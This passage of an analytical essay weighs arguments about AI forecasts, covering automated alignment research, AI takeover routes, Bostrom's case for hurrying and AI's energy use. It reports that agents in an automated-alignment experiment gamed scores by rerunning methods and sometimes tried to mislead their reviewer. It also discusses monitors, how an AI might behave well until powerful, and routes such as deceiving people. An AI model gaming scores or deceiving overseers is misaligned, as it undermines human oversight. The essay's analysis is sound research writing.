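Arbital identifies two other causes of low answers. People tend to choose middling probabilities, so adding steps lowers the product. If someone split the table's last step into checking and adoption and gave each 0.6, the answer would drop to 10%, although nothing about the world had changed. People also forget that an event can happen in more than one way. If there were a 10% chance of solving the problem another way if the AI route failed, the overall chance would be about 25%.

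In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the blogger jefftk defends the method against Yudkowsky, who had called one of jefftk's posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. The post estimated the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics is itself a bet that future technology will solve a problem, since people have their bodies frozen in the hope that someone will later revive them. jefftk points out that his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of no other likely route to revival. He says that listing the steps makes people think about what could go wrong and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to be too optimistic about plans. Businesses use the same method to estimate how many potential customers will buy something, and he says it works much better than guessing the total.

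But businesses can measure how many customers pass each step, and nobody can do that for an AI that doesn't exist yet. The steps are worth listing, as jefftk says, but Yudkowsky is right to distrust the exact number that comes from multiplying them. The table is most useful for showing which step someone is relying on. Anyone who thinks 17% is too low has to say which number is wrong or which other route is missing.

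*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns of the opposite error, in which a long list of ways for something to happen can make it look too likely. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works, but if the true chance of each is 2%, the total is only 18%. So a list of ten ways AI might solve a problem deserves as much scrutiny as a list of ten obstacles.

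### "AI can't do this yet"

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a forecast because today's AI can't do something. This argument also has missing premises. It works only if the failure is real and not the result of a poor test, the missing ability is necessary for what the forecaster predicts, and nobody finds a way to supply it in time.

The comments on *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*, a forum post from the time of GPT-3, show how weak arguments from AI's current failures can be. One commenter compared the situation to a "god of the gaps", an argument that uses God to explain whatever science can't, and so explains less as science advances. The commenter felt that once language models learned to do something, it no longer counted. The post's author agreed that pointing to failures was "not a very strong form of argument" and said the main argument rested on what the models could do.

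A reader of Astral Codex Ten had doubted AI partly because of a claim that systems trained by imitation can't keep learning as people do. The reader was swayed by the argument that AI companies could put far more effort into research if their current methods stopped working. But this argument also relies on future research, and being able to do more research doesn't show that the companies would find the missing method by any particular date.

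Suppose a sceptic thinks there is an 80% chance that the predicted event requires an ability that AI systems lack, and a 50% chance that, if so, they will still lack it on the forecast date. There is then a 40% chance that the missing ability will block the event. A forecaster who gave the event a 50% chance without considering this should lower it to 30%, which is a large change but doesn't justify dismissing the forecast.

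The sceptic's case is stronger if the gap has lasted through several generations of models and the sceptic can explain why. A good explanation also predicts which other tasks AI will fail at, so people can test it. LeCun's argument about video nearly meets this standard for robots, but not for mathematics or AI research.

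## Does that answer work for alignment, takeover, disease and energy?

People in four well-known disputes rely on predictions about what a future AI will do. AI companies hope it will make later systems safe, while pessimists expect it to invent ways of overpowering people. Optimists expect it to cure diseases and to make up for the energy it uses. The evidence is strongest for AI making later systems safe, but only for problems that people already know how to measure.

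### Using AI to make AI safe

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to solve this problem for AI much smarter than people. OpenAI said people wouldn't be able to supervise such systems reliably, so it planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" first. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said the team would then ask this AI to "figure out how to align superintelligence". OpenAI promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and aimed to solve the problem by mid-2027.

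The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it after Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike joined Anthropic, which has since published several experiments of this kind. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human help. A month later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether language models could help align themselves. Its agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and Anthropic says they did better than human researchers.

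The broadest test came in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and received a score. They could see one another's results before trying again.

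The score measures how far a method moves the model towards perfect behaviour:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 40% to 85%, for example, closes 75% of the gap. The agents weren't allowed to use test questions for training or copy answers from a stronger model. A method also failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

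Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Their top methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, also proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans had at most eight hours each and couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say they "do not treat this as a direct comparison".

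Anthropic's chart for deception makes Claude's advantage over humans look larger than it was. It shows Claude closing 85% of the gap and humans 20%, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one, which means the best human method closed roughly two thirds of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that the agents could choose a promising method without help. But people had already chosen the failures and the tests, which takes a good deal of research taste.

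Yudkowsky and Soares have a more basic objection. They think an AI capable of working out how to align a superintelligence would be so powerful that people would already have to trust it, while an AI weak enough to be safe wouldn't find the answer.

Supporters of automated alignment reply that checking a solution is easier than finding one, and that people can build trust in steps, with each model helping to align a slightly stronger one. Chen and colleagues tried one such step. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. This is an impressive result for so little work, but Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent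 rate. The early version had also received some alignment training beforehand.

Suppose each step of such a plan has a 5% chance of containing a serious error that nobody notices. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one such error in ten steps is about 40%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that missing an error is in one way worse than finding no solution. If the AI finds no solution, people know they have failed and can stop, but if they miss an error, they will go ahead believing the system is safe.

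The agents sometimes cheated. Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had rerun an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. In eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the cheating affected the methods that Chen and colleagues reported. But the agents, the reviewer and the monitors were all Claude Opus 4.8, and the agents often wrote down their intentions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the experiment doesn't show that people could catch an AI that tried hard to hide its cheating.

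The half-hour tests also made the work unusually fast. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days. If each test took a week, five agents would need about 30 weeks to try 150 methods, and AI companies could release several stronger models in that time.

The alignment argument therefore depends mostly on whether people can check the answer. The evidence is good for failures that have reliable tests, but very weak for the failure that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most, an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. Such an AI would pass the tests.

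### How could an AI without hands take over?

People who doubt that AI could overpower humanity often point out that it has no hands. Yudkowsky's best-known reply is that a superhuman scientist would find a way to build tools that act for it in the physical world. In a 2022 essay, he imagined an AI that orders proteins from commercial laboratories and persuades somebody to mix them. The proteins assemble into a tiny factory that makes "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air. These machines spread around the world, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same time.

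*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) compares this story with real research. Yudkowsky seems to have invented the phrase, but a group of scientists tried to develop something related in the early 2000s. They wanted to build strong carbon structures by placing atoms mechanically, and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

They began with placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool this small can't simply let go of the atoms, because it holds them by a chemical bond. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one and then ripping your hand away. In one simulation, the better of two tools failed to leave the atoms behind four times out of five. The tools were also likely to stick to each other. A later simulation found that the better tool worked every time, though titotal is sceptical.

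Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. The team gave up on diamond after ten months, having obtained only a few poor images of its surface. Building anything useful would require placing far more than two atoms. Even if each placement worked 99.9% of the time, a structure needing 10,000 placements would be built correctly only about once in 22,000 attempts, unless the machine could find and correct its mistakes.

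titotal expects this kind of nanotechnology to take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it is possible at all. Moriarty told titotal that "marauding swarms of nanobots won't be with us anytime soon". Yudkowsky's own record on the subject is poor, since he guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the current rate of research isn't the right guide, because the question is what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. He guessed that they would have about a 50% chance of building some kind of powerful nanofactory, but only a 5% chance of building one from diamondoid. titotal agreed that self-replicating machines more impressive than bacteria are probably possible, but thought that the experiments would take too long, because laboratory staff work at human speed and an automated laboratory would probably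 take years to build.

Kokotajlo thought developing nanotechnology could take less than a year if the superintelligences had "an obedient human nation of servants". titotal asked why an AI that controlled a nation would need nanotechnology. This is a serious problem for the argument, because nanotechnology is supposed to explain how an AI that can't do physical work itself could gain power, and an AI with a nation of servants already has people to do that work.

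But titotal's question also suggests why the danger doesn't depend on nanobots. An AI might hire or deceive people, take control of robots, or design a virus. The argument for takeover holds if any one of these routes works, and titotal doesn't claim to have refuted them all. Kokotajlo said that if nanotechnology took ten years or longer, the AIs would probably have better ways to take over.

The weakest premise is that an AI could complete at least one route before people noticed and stopped it. The evidence for diamondoid machines is very poor. An AI could hire people without any new science, so slow experiments wouldn't stop it, but it would have to keep many people working without any of them raising the alarm. OpenAI's agents showed in July that AI can break into other companies' computers, but that is much easier than holding power against people who fight back. Pessimists are right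 that refuting one route isn't enough, but they still need to name another and give evidence for it.

### Would cures justify hurrying?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the most careful version of the argument that AI could save so many lives that people should accept a large risk to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", and about 170,000 people already die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

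His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about another 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone immediately. Building it now gives people a longer expected life than never building it if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%.

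The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The time it takes to develop the treatments matters much less. If they arrived ten years after the superintelligence, the limit would fall only from 97% to about 96%. Slow clinical trials are therefore a weak objection to Bostrom's model. A much stronger objection is that nobody knows whether medicine can stop people from ageing.

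In many of Bostrom's more detailed models, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it fully. He expects safety research to go especially well during the pause, partly because the AI could help with it. His argument from cures therefore relies partly on automated alignment research, whose success is uncertain.

Bostrom's model also overstates the harm of a short pause. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. If there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone, the model's death rate makes a one-year pause worthwhile only if it reduces that risk to below about 18%. With the real death rate, reducing it to 19.4% is enough. The difference matters less for long delays, because more of today's young people would grow old.

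Critics mainly object that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. He himself showed in 2003 that if future generations count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it reduces the risk of extinction. He replied that the new paper's subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, makes the restriction clear, that governments usually consider an even narrower group, and that he wasn't claiming this was the right view overall. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that a full answer must include other important factors. Readers can easily overlook that warning. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, headed its summary "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

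Rapid medical progress could even be a reason to wait. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. They could then spend 50 years making AI safer, with no greater risk of dying in that time than they face over ten years today. If less powerful AI could slow ageing, there would be less need to hurry to build a more dangerous kind.

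Bostrom rightly includes the chance that AI won't do what people want, which simpler versions of the argument leave out. His conclusion depends mostly on two other assumptions: that ageing can be cured and that only people alive today count. Little evidence supports the first, since drugs that AI has helped to discover have so far done no better than average in trials of whether they work. The second is a moral judgement that many people reject.

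### Will AI make up for its energy use?

Some supporters of AI accept that it uses a lot of electricity but expect it to help solve climate change. Eric Schmidt said in 2024 that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, was more cautious, saying in 2025 that AI could offset the extra emissions from data centres "if adoption of the technology is widespread".

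The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates how much the wide use of existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions. These applications include finding the most efficient factory settings, choosing better vehicle routes and controlling heating and cooling in buildings. Two IEA experts, writing in RiEnergia, give the highest figure for data centres in 2035. The data-centre figures cover all computing, not just AI.

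| | Million tonnes of CO₂ a year |
|---|---|
| All fuel burned worldwide, 2024 | 35,000 |
| Data centres in 2024 | 180 |
| Data centres in 2035, main projection | About 350 |
| Data centres in 2035, rapid growth | About 500 |
| Possible savings from existing AI applications in 2035 | 1,400 |

Achieving between a quarter and just over a third of the possible savings would offset data centres' emissions. Solving climate change would require much larger cuts. Even the full 1,400 million tonnes is only 4% of emissions from burning fuel in 2024, or about 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025).

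The savings are also a projection, while much of the extra electricity use can already be measured. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, and that those built mainly for AI used 50% more. The IEA expects data centres' total use to roughly double between 2025 and 2030. It sees "no momentum" that would ensure widespread use of the energy-saving applications, and says their effect could be marginal even in 2035. Energy companies told the agency that their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills.

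Savings can also lead people to use more energy. If self-driving cars make driving easier, for instance, some people will stop taking the train. Similarly, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but people now use AI to make videos and run agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. The IEA thinks existing AI applications could save about 3% of the world's energy by 2035, but economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1–4%, which at the upper end would cancel out the savings.

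Supporters can fairly reply that these estimates leave out new inventions. A superhuman scientist might design much better batteries or solar panels, and people would adopt clean energy faster if it became far cheaper. But countries would still have to build the factories, power stations and grids. So the argument depends mainly on people applying the solution, and the slow uptake of existing AI applications is evidence against that.

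Waiting also does harm because carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere. If governments could cut emissions by 10% now but put it off for ten years because they expect AI to solve the problem, the delay would add 35 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Existing AI applications would take 25 years to offset that, even with all the savings the IEA considers possible.
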